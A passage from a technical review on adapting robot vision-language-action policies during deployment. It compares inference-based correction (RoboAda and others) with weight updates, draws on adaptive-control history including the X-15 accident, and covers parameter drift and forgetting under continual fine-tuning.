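The new training accounts for 76% of the total improvement in TTT-VLA, 93% in VANE and 64% in Juno. Learning to predict the gripper's position or the next images apparently gives a policy better features, whether or not it is updated later. The effect was larger in Juno's real-robot tests, where the original policy failed all 20 trials with a new background and the frozen Juno policy succeeded in 15.

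The gains from updating are also close to the benchmark's noise. Juno's figures come from four runs, probably 96 attempts per task, which gives its 4.2-point gain a standard error of about 3.3 points. VANE's gains are smaller. Each version would need about 7,700 independent attempts for a 1.5-point gain at a success rate near 68% to equal twice its standard error. At one minute per attempt, testing each version on a real arm would take more than five days of continuous operation.

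## When is it better to infer what has changed than to update the weights?

Suppose a motor weakens and a robot arm starts to move half as far as its policy commands. A separate mechanism could infer that the arm is weak and double the commands, or updates to the policy's weights could make it command larger movements. Mid-task weight updates have mostly brought vision-language-action policies small gains, so it matters when inference is enough.

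If the robot infers what has changed and leaves its weights alone, engineers can inspect what it inferred and clear it to restore the policy they tested. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025) add in *Dejavu* that updating a large policy on a robot takes a lot of computing power, may damage abilities gained in pretraining, and makes behaviour hard to reproduce on another robot. Inspection is a stronger advantage than being able to restore the tested policy, because engineers can also undo a weight update from a saved copy, but they can't identify a weak motor by reading a few million altered weights.

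Inference handles only the kinds of change that engineers or the training process allowed for, so other changes may require updating the weights. If a robot's gripper loses a finger, for example, no rescaling of the arm's commands will let it pick up a cup. The robot needs a different grasp, and the frozen policy may not contain one. Smith and colleagues' simulated quadruped reached this limit on ice and needed fine-tuning.

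### Working out how weak the arm is

*RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the policy and its plan, and changes only the commands that carry out the plan. The policy plans a chunk of commands at a time. After each chunk, an inverse model trained beforehand on the unchanged robot uses readings of the robot's own motion to compute the command that the unchanged robot would have needed to move that way.

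If the arm receives a forward command of 0.4 and moves half as far as it should, the inverse model returns 0.2. Every step therefore supplies a pair of numbers, the command sent (x) and the inverse model's output (ν). For each of the arm's six axes of movement, RoboAda compares three hypotheses:

- The robot is unchanged: ν = x.
- The robot scales and offsets every command: ν = ax + b.
- The offset also depends on the robot's state: ν = ax + b(state). This covers a heavy object that pulls the hand down only after the gripper closes.

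Least squares fits a and b. Before new pairs enter the fit, each hypothesis has to predict them, and its score L changes accordingly:

L ← 0.6L + 0.25 × (log-probability of the new pairs under the hypothesis)

The weight of a hypothesis, w, is proportional to e^L. Old evidence fades by the factor 0.6 with each chunk, and a flexible hypothesis gains nothing by fitting data after the fact. The next commands minimise the expected squared error over the weighted hypotheses. Ignoring the uncertainty in a and b, the command for a planned movement p is

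x = Σ w·a(p − b) / Σ w·a²

Suppose the planned movement is 0.4. If the arm is certain to move half as far as commanded, the command is 0.8. If "unchanged" and "half" are equally likely, the command is only 0.48, and if "half" has a 95% probability, it is 0.73. The rule is cautious because an unnecessary correction causes a larger error than a missing one. Doubling the command on a healthy arm overshoots by 0.4, while failing to correct a weak arm leaves it 0.2 short.

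In simulation, the fitted scale reached its true value within four to six chunks, and a payload appeared as a downward offset that began at the grasp. An engineer can interpret the scale and the offset directly, unlike the eight unitless numbers in RMA's latent context. The correction cannot fully compensate on large movements because commands are capped. If the largest permitted command is 1, a half-strength arm cannot carry out a planned 0.7, which would require a command of 1.4.

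### Eight methods on the same episodes

Zhang, Jin and colleagues re-implemented seven other methods around one frozen policy, Cosmos Policy, and gave them all the same data from the inverse model. Two of the seven are new here: ALRA, which fits a scale and an offset by gradient steps, and the "TTT layer", a small linear layer that takes one gradient step per chunk. The physical changes included weakened commands, a softer controller, a hidden payload and weak joints.

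| Method | What adapts | Success after a physical change | Success with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Nothing | 33.0% | 95.0% |
| TTT layer | Linear layer | 30.2% | 47.5% |
| AdaJEPA | Last layer of a predictive model | 39.8% | 93.8% |
| Sandwich-Residuals | Small added modules | 42.5% | 87.5% |
| RMA-style | Latent context | 44.8% | 90.0% |
| JEPA-TTT | Predictive model | 45.5% | 86.3% |
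| ALRA | Scale and offset | 46.8% | 95.0% |
| GrBAL | Meta-learned predictive model | 52.3% | 81.3% |
| RoboAda | Weighted hypotheses | 69.6% | 95.0% |

RoboAda also beat the best alternative on three other policies, by 12 to 18 points.

The last column matters more for safety, because an adaptive robot keeps adapting even when nothing is wrong with it. GrBAL gained 19.3 points after a physical change but lost 13.7 on a healthy robot. At those rates, it beats the frozen policy only if more than about 42% of attempts are on a changed robot. On two of the other policies, it lost 25 points with no change. RoboAda also did some harm, losing up to 3.8 points on the other policies. The TTT layer did worst, but the research it comes from does not deal with robot dynamics, so its 47.5% is weak evidence about test-time training in general.

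The RMA-style method makes no weight updates during deployment and still lost 5 points on the healthy robot, while ALRA takes gradient steps and lost none, so frozen weights don't explain the ranking. Unlike the seven other methods, RoboAda gives an explicit weight to the possibility that nothing has changed. VANE rejects most proposed updates for a similar purpose.

### Why a single fitted model chases noise

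One test adds random disturbances to the commands, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. Over a chunk of 16 steps, the average disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.3/√16 = 0.075. A model that always fits an offset will estimate one of roughly that size even without a lasting offset. The controller will then correct for it in the next chunk, when the disturbances have a different average, so the correction adds error. The lasting offsets in the same group of tests were at most 0.04, so a false offset estimated from one chunk is often larger than a real one. Averaging over more chunks would help but would also slow the response to a real change.

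Zhang, Jin and colleagues ran each hypothesis separately to measure this effect. Under disturbances that average zero, the frozen policy succeeded 58.9% of the time. The scale-and-offset hypothesis alone lowered this to 50.9% and the state-dependent one to 31.2%, while the weighted combination raised it to 62.8%. Under lasting physical changes, all three versions scored between 75.6% and 76.8%. Weighting the hypotheses therefore helped by avoiding unnecessary corrections, and made almost no difference when the robot had changed.

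There are good reasons to interpret RoboAda's lead cautiously. All the experiments are in simulation, and RoboAda's developers wrote the competing implementations, adapting methods that were not designed for policies that plan in chunks. Scaling or shifting a command can largely undo most of the changes tested. The changes were also partly foreseen, since the researchers tuned RoboAda's starting assumptions on synthetic robots with scales from 0.25 to 1.6, a range that includes the tested values of 0.3 and 0.5. This tuning probably matters little, though, because a version of the scale-and-offset hypothesis with hand-set assumptions did almost as well.

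GrBAL also did best in the most severe condition, which combined doubled friction in every joint with an error in gravity compensation. It succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 55.0% for RoboAda and 6.7% for the frozen policy. GrBAL's network may better represent how the joints affect one another, since RoboAda treats each axis largely separately.

### The same kind of signal, used to update the weights

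*Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for weight updates. The method also measures the gap between commanded and actual motion, but uses it to train low-rank adapters inside the policy. On two real arms, with 100 attempts per policy on each arm, success rose from 38–43% to 71–76%. These gains are far larger than those of most other methods that update a vision-language-action policy during deployment. In simulation without added faults, success changed from 97.0% to 95.8% for one policy and from 91.1% to 92.6% for another, so updating the weights need not greatly reduce performance when the robot is working properly.

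The updates helped the new arm about as much as the one that had been in use for a year, so they probably corrected something common to both arms, and only partly the effects of wear.

Lee and colleagues also tried keeping the policy frozen and subtracting the average error of the last chunk from the next commands. In simulation this lowered success from 41.7% to 23.6%, while updating the adapters raised it to 44.2%. The simple correction tries to remove every gap between command and motion, including the normal lag of a healthy arm, which was already present in the policy's training data. RoboAda's inverse model allows for that lag because it trained on the unchanged robot, so this result may not apply to RoboAda. RoboAda's comparison did not include Lee and colleagues' method, so it is unclear which would do better on the same robot.

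Updating the policy also moves the reference point for the correction. The training target is

target = command − (actual motion − command)

For the half-strength arm, a command of 0.4 produces a motion of 0.2 and a target of 0.6. Once the policy learns to send 0.6, the arm moves 0.3 and the target becomes 0.9, which exceeds the correct value of 0.8. Only the small learning rate and a penalty on moving far from the original weights limit this growth. RoboAda compares the motion with the frozen policy's plan, which stays at 0.4, so its correction settles at 0.8.

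### Faults that joint sensors miss

Both methods depend on accurate joint readings. Suppose a sensor slips by 2°, so that it reads 30° when the joint is at 32°. If the policy commands 30°, the measured error is zero even though the hand is in the wrong place. Only the camera images show the fault.

*Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) infers such faults from the robot's own failed attempts. A context encoder compresses the images, joint readings and actions from one attempt into a single vector, which adjusts the policy on the next attempt. Vectors from several attempts can be added together. On four precise tasks with real arms, sensor offsets cut average success from 88.8% to 5.0%. Using one failed attempt as context raised it to 46.3%, and using up to six attempts raised it to 75.0%. The method works only for the kinds of fault it trained on,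 and it can't adapt during an attempt, so the early failures have to be safe.

*Reflective VLA* (Lian, Yu and Zhang, 2026) adapts the policy within an attempt by giving it recent actions together with images from before and after each one. In simulation, this raised success by 5.4 and 4.2 points on two sets of altered conditions. Comparison with a version that had the same history but no "after" images showed that seeing the results of its actions helped the policy more than a longer memory did.

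### Remembered attempts and demonstrations

*Dejavu* stores whole attempts. At each step, it retrieves a visually similar moment from an attempt at a similar task, and a small network adjusts the frozen policy's action to make the next image resemble what followed in that attempt. The network stops training before deployment, after which only the memory grows.

On four real tasks, average success rose from 25.8% to 50.8% with up to 300 stored steps per task, and to 70.2% with up to 1,000. Copying the retrieved action directly lowered success to 18.2%, because the retrieved scene rarely matches the current one closely enough. Wu and colleagues store only successful attempts during deployment, so a robot that always fails under new conditions adds no new examples to retrieve. The search also relies on images, which don't show whether an arm is weak. The method therefore seems better suited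 to unfamiliar scenes than to hidden mechanical faults.

A policy can learn from failures in context if it receives rewards. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains a memory module on records of behaviour that improves from one attempt to the next, then freezes all the weights. On a real arm that places fruit in containers, the success rate rose from 42% on the first attempt to 62% on the fourth, compared with 47% for the original policy. On simulated tasks absent from the module's training, it averaged 60.6%, compared with 60.8% for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that updates the weights. So for tasks related to the training set, learning in context can work about as well as updating the weights.

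*StellaVLA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy a single demonstration, which software has converted into a written plan with key images and descriptions of the movements. On a benchmark of tasks that differ from training, the policy scored 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for the next best. According to the paper, the policies π0.7 and Qwen-RobotManip use other context instead. π0.7 takes subtask instructions and images of intermediate goals, while Qwen-RobotManip uses recent observations and actions to adapt to the robot's current dynamics.

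Context can also lower performance. On standard tasks, StellaVLA's policy succeeded 98.8% of the time with the correct demonstration, 62.4% with none and 44.9% with one from the wrong task. A similar policy trained without demonstrations scored 96.6%, so the drop to 62.4% mostly reflects the policy's learned dependence on having one. A fixed demonstration also can't help the robot replan after it has drifted off course, and success on the harder long tasks was close to zero.

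### Matching the method to the change

| What has changed | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Motor strength, load or a steady offset | Infer it from joint readings and correct the commands |
| A joint sensor has slipped | Infer it from images of earlier attempts |
| The task is new but made of familiar movements | Put a demonstration or a stored success in context |
| Many joints have changed in ways that interact | Update a predictive model, and switch it off when the robot is healthy |
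| The robot needs a movement that the policy lacks | Update the policy's weights between tasks, with a reward |

For most mechanical faults, inference is the better first choice because it is faster and an engineer can check the result. Recognising when inference is no longer enough is hard, but RoboAda's scores could help. If none of the three hypotheses predicts the robot's motion well, the method probably can't represent the change. If one predicts the motion accurately and the robot still drops the cup, the plan is probably wrong, so executing it better won't help.

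## Why can a controller that adjusts itself become unstable?

A controller that adjusts itself contains two feedback loops. The inner loop uses the error in the robot's motion to correct that motion. The outer loop uses the same error to change how the inner loop corrects the motion. The combination can fail even when each loop works well separately. Engineers have known this since they built self-adjusting autopilots in the 1950s. That work grew into the field of adaptive control, which explains several failures that can also affect learned robot policies.

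### Autopilots that tuned themselves

The same movement of an aircraft's control surface has a large effect in dense air and almost none in thin air, so a fixed autopilot suits only part of a flight. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe an early remedy called the MIT rule, published in 1958. It changes a control parameter θ continuously during flight:

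dθ/dt = −γ e ∂e/∂θ

Here e is the difference between the aircraft's motion and that of a reference model, and γ sets the speed of adaptation. The rule is gradient descent on the squared error. It could become unstable, especially when there was a lag between measuring the error and adjusting θ.

One of the three X-15 rocket aircraft carried a different system, the MH-96. It multiplied the error in the aircraft's turning rate by a gain to get a correction, and it kept that gain as high as possible. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised the gain until the controls began a small, fast oscillation, which marked the limit of stability, then lowered the gain if the oscillation grew too large.

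The system worked well on most of its 65 flights. It damped the aircraft's swings earlier during re-entry than a fixed-gain system did, and NASA judged it superior for flights out of the atmosphere. But a large, slow command could saturate the electronics and hide the fast oscillation that the gain changer monitored. The gain then rose when it should have fallen. The control surfaces could move no faster than 26° per second, and an oscillation that drove them at that limit sustained itself. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

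### The accident of 1967

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft to an altitude of 81 km. An electrical disturbance began about a minute after launch, the heading drifted, and the aircraft entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at 36 km, in an inverted dive. The MH-96 then began to oscillate, which prevented it from lowering the gain as the air thickened. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later, according to the timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr), and Adams was killed.

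According to NASA's biography of the pilot, *Michael J. Adams*, the original accident board concluded that Adams had let the heading drift because of distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, and that the adaptive system had then caused the break-up. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) re-examined the accident for NASA to settle lingering questions about the aircraft's systems.

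Barshi and colleagues, who took part in that review, attribute more of the accident to the equipment. They conclude that arcing in an untested experiment started the accident and left the pilot without reliable control. The two inquiries therefore differ over what led to the spin, but they agree that the adaptive system's oscillations destroyed the aircraft. Barshi and colleagues add that switching the system off would probably have prevented the oscillations.

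In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight with a modern adaptive controller, and the aircraft recovered. They had no recorded flight data and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The result shows that the newer design tolerates that fault, but it is weak evidence for their claim that the design would have made every X-15 flight safe.

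### What a stability proof guarantees

By about 1980, researchers had replaced trial and error with proofs of stability. Most of these proofs used a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that measures how far the whole system is from its desired state. If this quantity can never rise, the system's distance from that state cannot grow without limit.

A one-dimensional case shows the method. Suppose a robot's error x grows by itself at a rate a, and the controller applies u = −kx with an adjustable gain k:

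dx/dt = ax + u

dk/dt = γx²

The gain rises as long as there is an error. Let k* be any fixed gain larger than a, which would be enough to stabilise the system. The Lyapunov function adds the error in the motion to the error in the gain:

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

Differentiating V and substituting the two equations gives

dV/dt = (a − k*)x²

This is never positive, so x and k stay bounded, and x goes to zero. The controller needs to know neither a nor k*.

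The proof doesn't guarantee that k reaches any particular value, or that x stays small before it converges to zero. With a = 1, γ = 0.1, a starting gain of zero and a starting error of 0.1, the error peaks at √(0.1² + 1/0.1), or about 3.2, more than thirty times its starting value. If x is the tilt of a robot that falls over at 1, the robot will fall even though the proof is correct.

The proof also assumes perfect measurements. If the controller measures x + n instead of x, dV/dt gains a term (k − k*)n². When k is above k* and x is small, this term can make V rise.

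### A gain that drifts on noise

The effect of that extra term is easy to calculate for a robot that acts in discrete steps. Let

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

u = −ky, where y = x + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and after each step the controller raises k by 0.1y². Substituting u shows that each step multiplies x by 1.2 − k. The loop is stable when this factor lies between −1 and 1, so k must be between 0.2 and 2.2.

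Without noise, the rule works. Starting from x = 1 and k = 0, x rises to 1.32 and then shrinks to zero, while k settles at 0.73. With noise, y is never exactly zero, and squaring it makes every update positive. Even at k = 1.2, the best possible gain without noise, k keeps rising. For a slowly changing gain, the average of y² is

0.01 × [1 + k²/(1 − (1.2 − k)²)]

| Gain k | Average y² | Average rise in k per step | Steps since k = 1.2 |
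|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.024 | 0.0024 | 0 |
| 1.7 | 0.049 | 0.0049 | 154 |
| 2.0 | 0.121 | 0.0121 | 197 |
| 2.2 | No finite value | No finite value | About 206 |

The first half of k's rise takes about three times as long as the second. Because the noise is random, an individual run may take tens of steps more or fewer. Once k passes 2.2, the error grows at every step and raises k faster. An error of 1 adds 0.1 to k in a single update, while an error of 3 adds 0.9.

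This is called parameter drift. For most of those 206 steps, the robot's motion looks acceptable. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) call this slow instability a new phenomenon that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

### The part of the robot that the model omits

In the continuous version of the example, drift would be harmless because any gain above a is stable. A real machine becomes unstable if the gain is too high, because motors lag, joints flex and computers take time. Engineers call such effects unmodelled dynamics when their model leaves them out.

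Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what such effects do to the algorithms with stability proofs. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which roughly means the number of stages of lag between command and output. Rohrs and colleagues gave the controller a first-order model and simulated a plant with an extra, well-damped lag about 15 times faster:

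plant = [2/(s + 1)] × [229/(s² + 30s + 229)]

Here s denotes differentiation with respect to time. The first factor alone is stable at any strength of feedback, but with the second included, a standard stability test limits that strength to about 17.

The controller's target was a constant 2.0. When the researchers added a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t to the measured output, the output appeared to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but the feedback parameter drifted until the system became unstable. With a target of zero, a constant disturbance of 3.0 eventually had the same effect. The algorithm multiplies the error by the measured output. The disturbance affects both, so their product includes the square of the disturbance, which does not average out to zero.

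Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so a smaller disturbance delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. The drifting gain above follows the same law, so halving its noise would extend the 206 steps to about 820.

They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory* describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. Their conclusion was too broad, because researchers found ways to change the update rules during the 1980s. But their criticism of the original proofs was sound, since no physical robot exactly satisfies the assumptions in those proofs.

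### Learning needs varied motion

A controller can also go wrong because its data is too uniform. Suppose it has to estimate both numbers in the plant x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t), whose true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1, while using the fixed command u = −x. The motion then follows

x(t+1) = (a − b)x(t)

The data determine only that a − b = 0.2, so the pair a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 fits them exactly as well as the true pair. The best gain is a/b, which is 1.2 for the true pair and 3 for the false one. If the controller uses a gain of 3, each step multiplies the real x by −1.8.

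The condition that rules this out is persistent excitation, which the convergence proof for residual models also assumed. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning*, define it for a vector φ, which contains the signals that multiply the unknown parameters. There must be a window length T and positive constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every time t,

c₁I ≤ ∫ φφᵀ dτ ≤ c₂I, integrated from t to t + T

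I is the identity matrix. The left-hand inequality requires the motion in every window to vary enough to reveal every combination of the parameters. In the example, φ = (x, −x), which always points along the same line.

Poor excitation, meaning that the robot's motion is too uniform to identify the parameters, can lead to bursting, in which long quiet periods alternate with sudden oscillations. While the robot moves smoothly, small errors can shift the parameter estimates away from their true values without any visible effect. Once the resulting controller gain makes the system unstable, the robot swings violently. These swings supply the varied data that was missing, so the estimates recover and the robot becomes quiet again. The estimates can then drift again, so a quiet period does not mean that the problem is fixed.

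Making the robot move more would help it learn, but this conflicts with its task. A robot learns little about its joints by carrying a full cup smoothly, and would learn more by shaking it. In the drift example, adding a random command with a standard deviation of 0.1 at k = 1.2 would raise the average y² by 41%, from 0.0244 to 0.0344. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this problem to Feldbaum's dual control of 1960, which requires each action to balance probing with caution. In reinforcement learning, the same conflict is called exploration versus exploitation.

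### Ways to stop the drift

A dead zone switches off learning when the error is small enough to be noise. In the drift example, suppose the controller updates k only when y is beyond ±0.7. If the noise never exceeds 0.3, then at k = 1.2 the largest y is 1.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.66, and the drift stops. Normally distributed noise has no maximum, but it would trigger an update only about once in 130,000 steps. The controller can still correct a real problem. Starting from x = 1 and k = 0 without noise, it stops learning at k = 0.67, well inside the stable range.

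*Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) gives the general forms of several such remedies. The table shows each remedy applied on its own to the drifting gain, starting from k = 1.2. Leakage steadily pulls the parameter towards a chosen value, and normalization divides the update by a quantity that grows with the signal.

| Remedy | Change to the rule | Effect on the drifting gain | Weakness |
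|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Update only when y is beyond ±0.7 | About one update in 130,000 steps | Smaller lasting errors remain |
| Bounded parameter | Never let k exceed 1.9 | k stops at 1.9 after about 190 steps | Typical error rises from 0.16 to 0.28 |
| Leakage towards zero | Subtract 0.003k at each step | k settles near 0.5 | k falls too low when the noise stops |
| Leakage towards a tested value | Subtract 0.02(k − 1.2) at each step | k settles near 1.34 | Resists changes that the robot needs |
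| Normalization | Divide the update by 1 + y² | No single update exceeds 0.1 | Drift continues almost as before |
| Slower adaptation | Raise k by 0.01y² | k reaches 2.2 after about 2,060 steps | Slower response to real changes |

Leakage towards zero can itself cause bursting. If the noise almost disappears, k falls from 1.2 to the lower limit of 0.2 in about 600 steps. The loop becomes unstable, and the error grows until it raises k again. One variant makes the leakage proportional to the size of the error, so it fades when the error is small.

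Slower adaptation helps when combined with the other remedies, though it doesn't stop the drift. If the gain changes much more slowly than the robot moves, engineers can treat the inner loop as if its gain were fixed and check its stability at each value. In the drift example, the gain changes too quickly for this near the limit, where k rises from 2.0 to 2.2 in about nine steps.

### Nonlinear and neural models

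Recent theory covers far more complicated models, including neural networks. Li (2026), in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, analyses a controller that refits its model to all past data at each step, then chooses the command that should bring the next output to its target. Li proves that the average squared tracking error falls to the variance of the noise, the lowest level possible, without requiring persistent excitation. The parameters need not be correct, because the model only has to predict well along the path the robot takes.

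The proof requires the true parameters to lie in a known, bounded set, and Li gives an example that shows why some such restriction matters. The true system has a narrow bump in its response near zero, and the controller has to locate the bump. The output starts at 1 and should go to 0. At every step, the controller's estimate places the bump exactly at the current output, which fits all earlier data because the system has never been at that output before. The controller doubles its command to compensate, but there is no bump there, so the output doubles. The controller then moves the estimated bump to the new output and repeats the error. A bounded set prevents this because the estimated bump cannot follow the output beyond the set's bounds.

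The other conditions are demanding too. At every step, the controller must find a nearly optimal fit to all its data, which ordinary gradient descent on a neural network doesn't guarantee. The model must also be invertible, so that for any desired next output there is a command that would produce it, and the commands must not grow without limit while the output looks normal. There can be small unmodelled dynamics, but Li leaves open how the permitted size depends on the network's architecture.

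The guaranteed speed of learning is very low for large models. With d parameters and normally distributed noise, the bound on the excess error shrinks roughly as

(1/T)^(2/(d+2))

where T is the number of steps. Halving it takes about 32 times as much data with 8 parameters, and about 10¹⁵ times as much with 98. Li constructs a system that learns this slowly, so a better proof could not improve the general bound for this controller. Many real systems may learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't identify them.

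### What carries over to deep policies

Several of the remedies resemble methods used in machine learning. Gaudio and colleagues compare leakage to regularization, which penalises large weights, and dead zones to early stopping. They also compare normalization to optimisers such as Adam, which scale each step by the size of recent gradients. VANE also limits drift by checking candidate updates, and AdaJEPA does so by returning to its original weights. Lee and colleagues penalise moving far from the original weights, which is leakage towards weights that have already been tested.

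Learned policies can have the same problem with saturation as the X-15. If a motor is at its limit, a larger command changes nothing, so the error remains and a learning rule that keeps responding to it will increase the command further. The controller designed by Dydek and colleagues estimates how much of the error comes from saturation and adapts only to the rest. A policy that updates from the gap between commanded and actual motion needs a similar correction.

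Persistent excitation is unattainable for a large policy. In a linear approximation around the current weights, each measurement constrains at most one direction in weight space. Even with a thousand measurements per step, an attempt of 160 steps would constrain at most 160,000 of the 7 billion directions in OpenVLA's weights. An update can move the weights along the remaining directions without changing the policy's behaviour on recent data. This is a good reason to update only a small adapter or a last layer, though even then some directions may remain unconstrained.

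Bounds are also harder to choose. An engineer can calculate that k must stay below 2.2, but nobody can calculate the corresponding region for a million weights. Keeping the weights close to their tested values is a reasonable substitute, but a small change in weights can still cause a large change in action.

The Lyapunov argument depends on a known relationship between the measured error and the parameters. A deep policy that adapts without a reward may have no such relationship, as PAD's failure in the maze showed. A legged robot also undergoes abrupt changes when its feet strike or leave the ground, which the smooth equations above omit. Finally, a deep policy can lose its ability to learn as training continues, and a stable gain does not prevent this.

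## How does a learned policy deteriorate when it keeps training on its own experience?

A neural policy can deteriorate even while every motor command stays within stable limits. It can lose a skill it is practising, forget one it has stopped practising, or become unable to learn new ones. If its success detector or sensors are wrong, it can also become very good at behaviour that doesn't achieve the intended task.

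### Losing tasks during practice

In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026) tracked seven long manipulation tasks individually while a vision-language-action policy kept training on all of them at once in simulation. The policy, SmolVLA, has 450 million weights and uses flow matching, which turns random numbers into a movement over several steps. Flow matching has no built-in setting for how widely to explore, so researchers add noise at each step.

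The study compared three ways of setting the noise: a fixed amount, an amount chosen by a small trained network, and an amount set by a controller. The controller added more noise when a situation was unfamiliar or the critic's reward estimate was low, and much less when the situation was familiar and going well. A task counted as collapsed if its success rate fell below half its starting value. The starting policy succeeded 64.8% of the time. The table shows averages over the last five evaluations of each run.

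| Exploration noise | Success in three runs | Collapsed tasks, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 31.6%, 47.2%, 51.0% | 4, 1, 0 |
| Learned | 31.7%, 16.9%, 26.2% | 4, 6, 5 |
| Controlled | 58.5%, 56.4%, 58.9% | 0, 0, 0 |

Collapse is hard to reverse because the policy learns only from rewarded attempts. When its success rate on a task falls to 2%, about two in three batches of 20 attempts contain no successes to learn from, while training on other tasks keeps changing the weights. In one fixed-noise run, the policy lost six tasks and improved on the seventh, which suggests that the tasks interfered with one another, though this wasn't measured directly.

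The controller used almost as much noise on average as the fixed setting, so its advantage probably came from where it applied the noise. But three runs per method are too few to be sure. If both methods were equally prone to collapse, a split at least this uneven would occur 40% of the time. The controller also gave no reliable gain on eight other simulated tasks and did worse on two of them.

None of the nine runs beat the starting policy, though preventing collapse kept most of its ability. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu list several possible reasons for the lack of improvement, including scarce rewards and very small updates, but their experiment can't distinguish between them.

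### Small changes in the weights

The updates were small. Over three rounds of training in a run with the controller, 96% of the weights in the part of the network that produces actions did not change at all. Rounding is a likely cause. The training recipe stored weights in a 16-bit format whose possible values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than 0.00006 to a weight of that size is lost.

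Yardımcı and Çoğurcu then tried keeping a more precise copy of the weights, so that small changes could add up instead of being rounded away. The action network's weights moved three to four times as far, and the policy lost all seven tasks with fixed noise and three with the controller. Rounding seems to have accidentally limited the damage, though these were single runs and they didn't retune the learning rate.

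The size of the change is a poor warning sign, though. In the main experiment, the action network changed by similar amounts under all three kinds of noise, whether or not the policy was losing tasks. An engineer would have to test each task separately to detect the loss.

Policies don't always collapse when they train on their own experience. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned vision-language-action policies with reinforcement learning. After an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data, the policies succeeded in all 30 trials on every task evaluated, but success on those tasks doesn't show whether they kept their other skills.

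### Forgetting what is no longer practised

A policy uses the same weights for many skills. If a robot practises only folding cloth, training can improve its folding but ruin its stacking, because the new data contains no examples of stacking. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured forgetting on real robot arms. They trained π0.5, a large pretrained policy, on demonstrations of five tasks, one after another. They then tested it on all five, scoring each task out of 100 for the steps completed.

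| Training | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task alone | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 52 | 85 |
| In sequence | 20 | 0 | 20 | 32 | 85 |
| In sequence, with replay | 100 | 95 | 100 | 96 | 95 |

Replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into the new training data, is the best-supported remedy. Storing 2% of the episodes was enough to prevent forgetting on average. The share of training batches drawn from the store also mattered. When it was only 5%, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 21 points.

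Results from simulation are more encouraging. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained large policies on a sequence of tasks with reinforcement learning and no replay. Average forgetting stayed below 2 percentage points, even when the camera position or lighting changed between tasks. The low forgetting depended on combining reinforcement learning, low-rank adapters and a large pretrained model. On one set of tasks, forgetting rose from 0.3 points to 78.7 when they replaced reinforcement learning with imitation, and to 40.9 when they updated all the weights instead of adapters. A much smaller network ended with an average success rate of 13%.

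Reinforcement learning changes a policy less than imitation does because it adjusts the probabilities of actions the policy already tries. If the policy chooses an action only once in a thousand attempts, reinforcement learning can rarely reward it. Imitation raises the probability of every demonstrated action, however unlikely it was before, which can require much larger changes.

The results from Zhu and colleagues on real arms don't directly contradict those of Hu and colleagues, because they come from imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. But Zhu and colleagues do give good reasons to distrust simulated tests of forgetting. The tasks in these tests resemble one another, and the policy may have seen them in pretraining. Some tests also set the scale of the robot's actions using data from tasks it hasn't learned yet. It is still unknown whether reinforcement learning with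 adapters prevents forgetting on a real robot that is used for a long time on varied tasks.

A skill that seems forgotten may be recoverable. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), two large policies lost 70 and 75 points on earlier simulated tasks when they trained without replay, but a few fine-tuning steps could restore lost skills. This helps only if somebody notices the loss, and on a working robot that may not happen until it fails at a task, for example by dropping a cup.

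Replay can also sample the most important moments of a task too rarely. If a gripper closes during 5 steps of a 160-step attempt, random sampling devotes only 3% of the replayed steps to the grasp. *PHASER* (2026) gives each phase of a task equal space in the store. In simulation, this improved average success by up to 31% over ordinary replay with the same budget.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that some forgetting is useful. A robot that learned to compensate for a worn joint should stop compensating once somebody replaces the joint.

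### Losing the ability to learn

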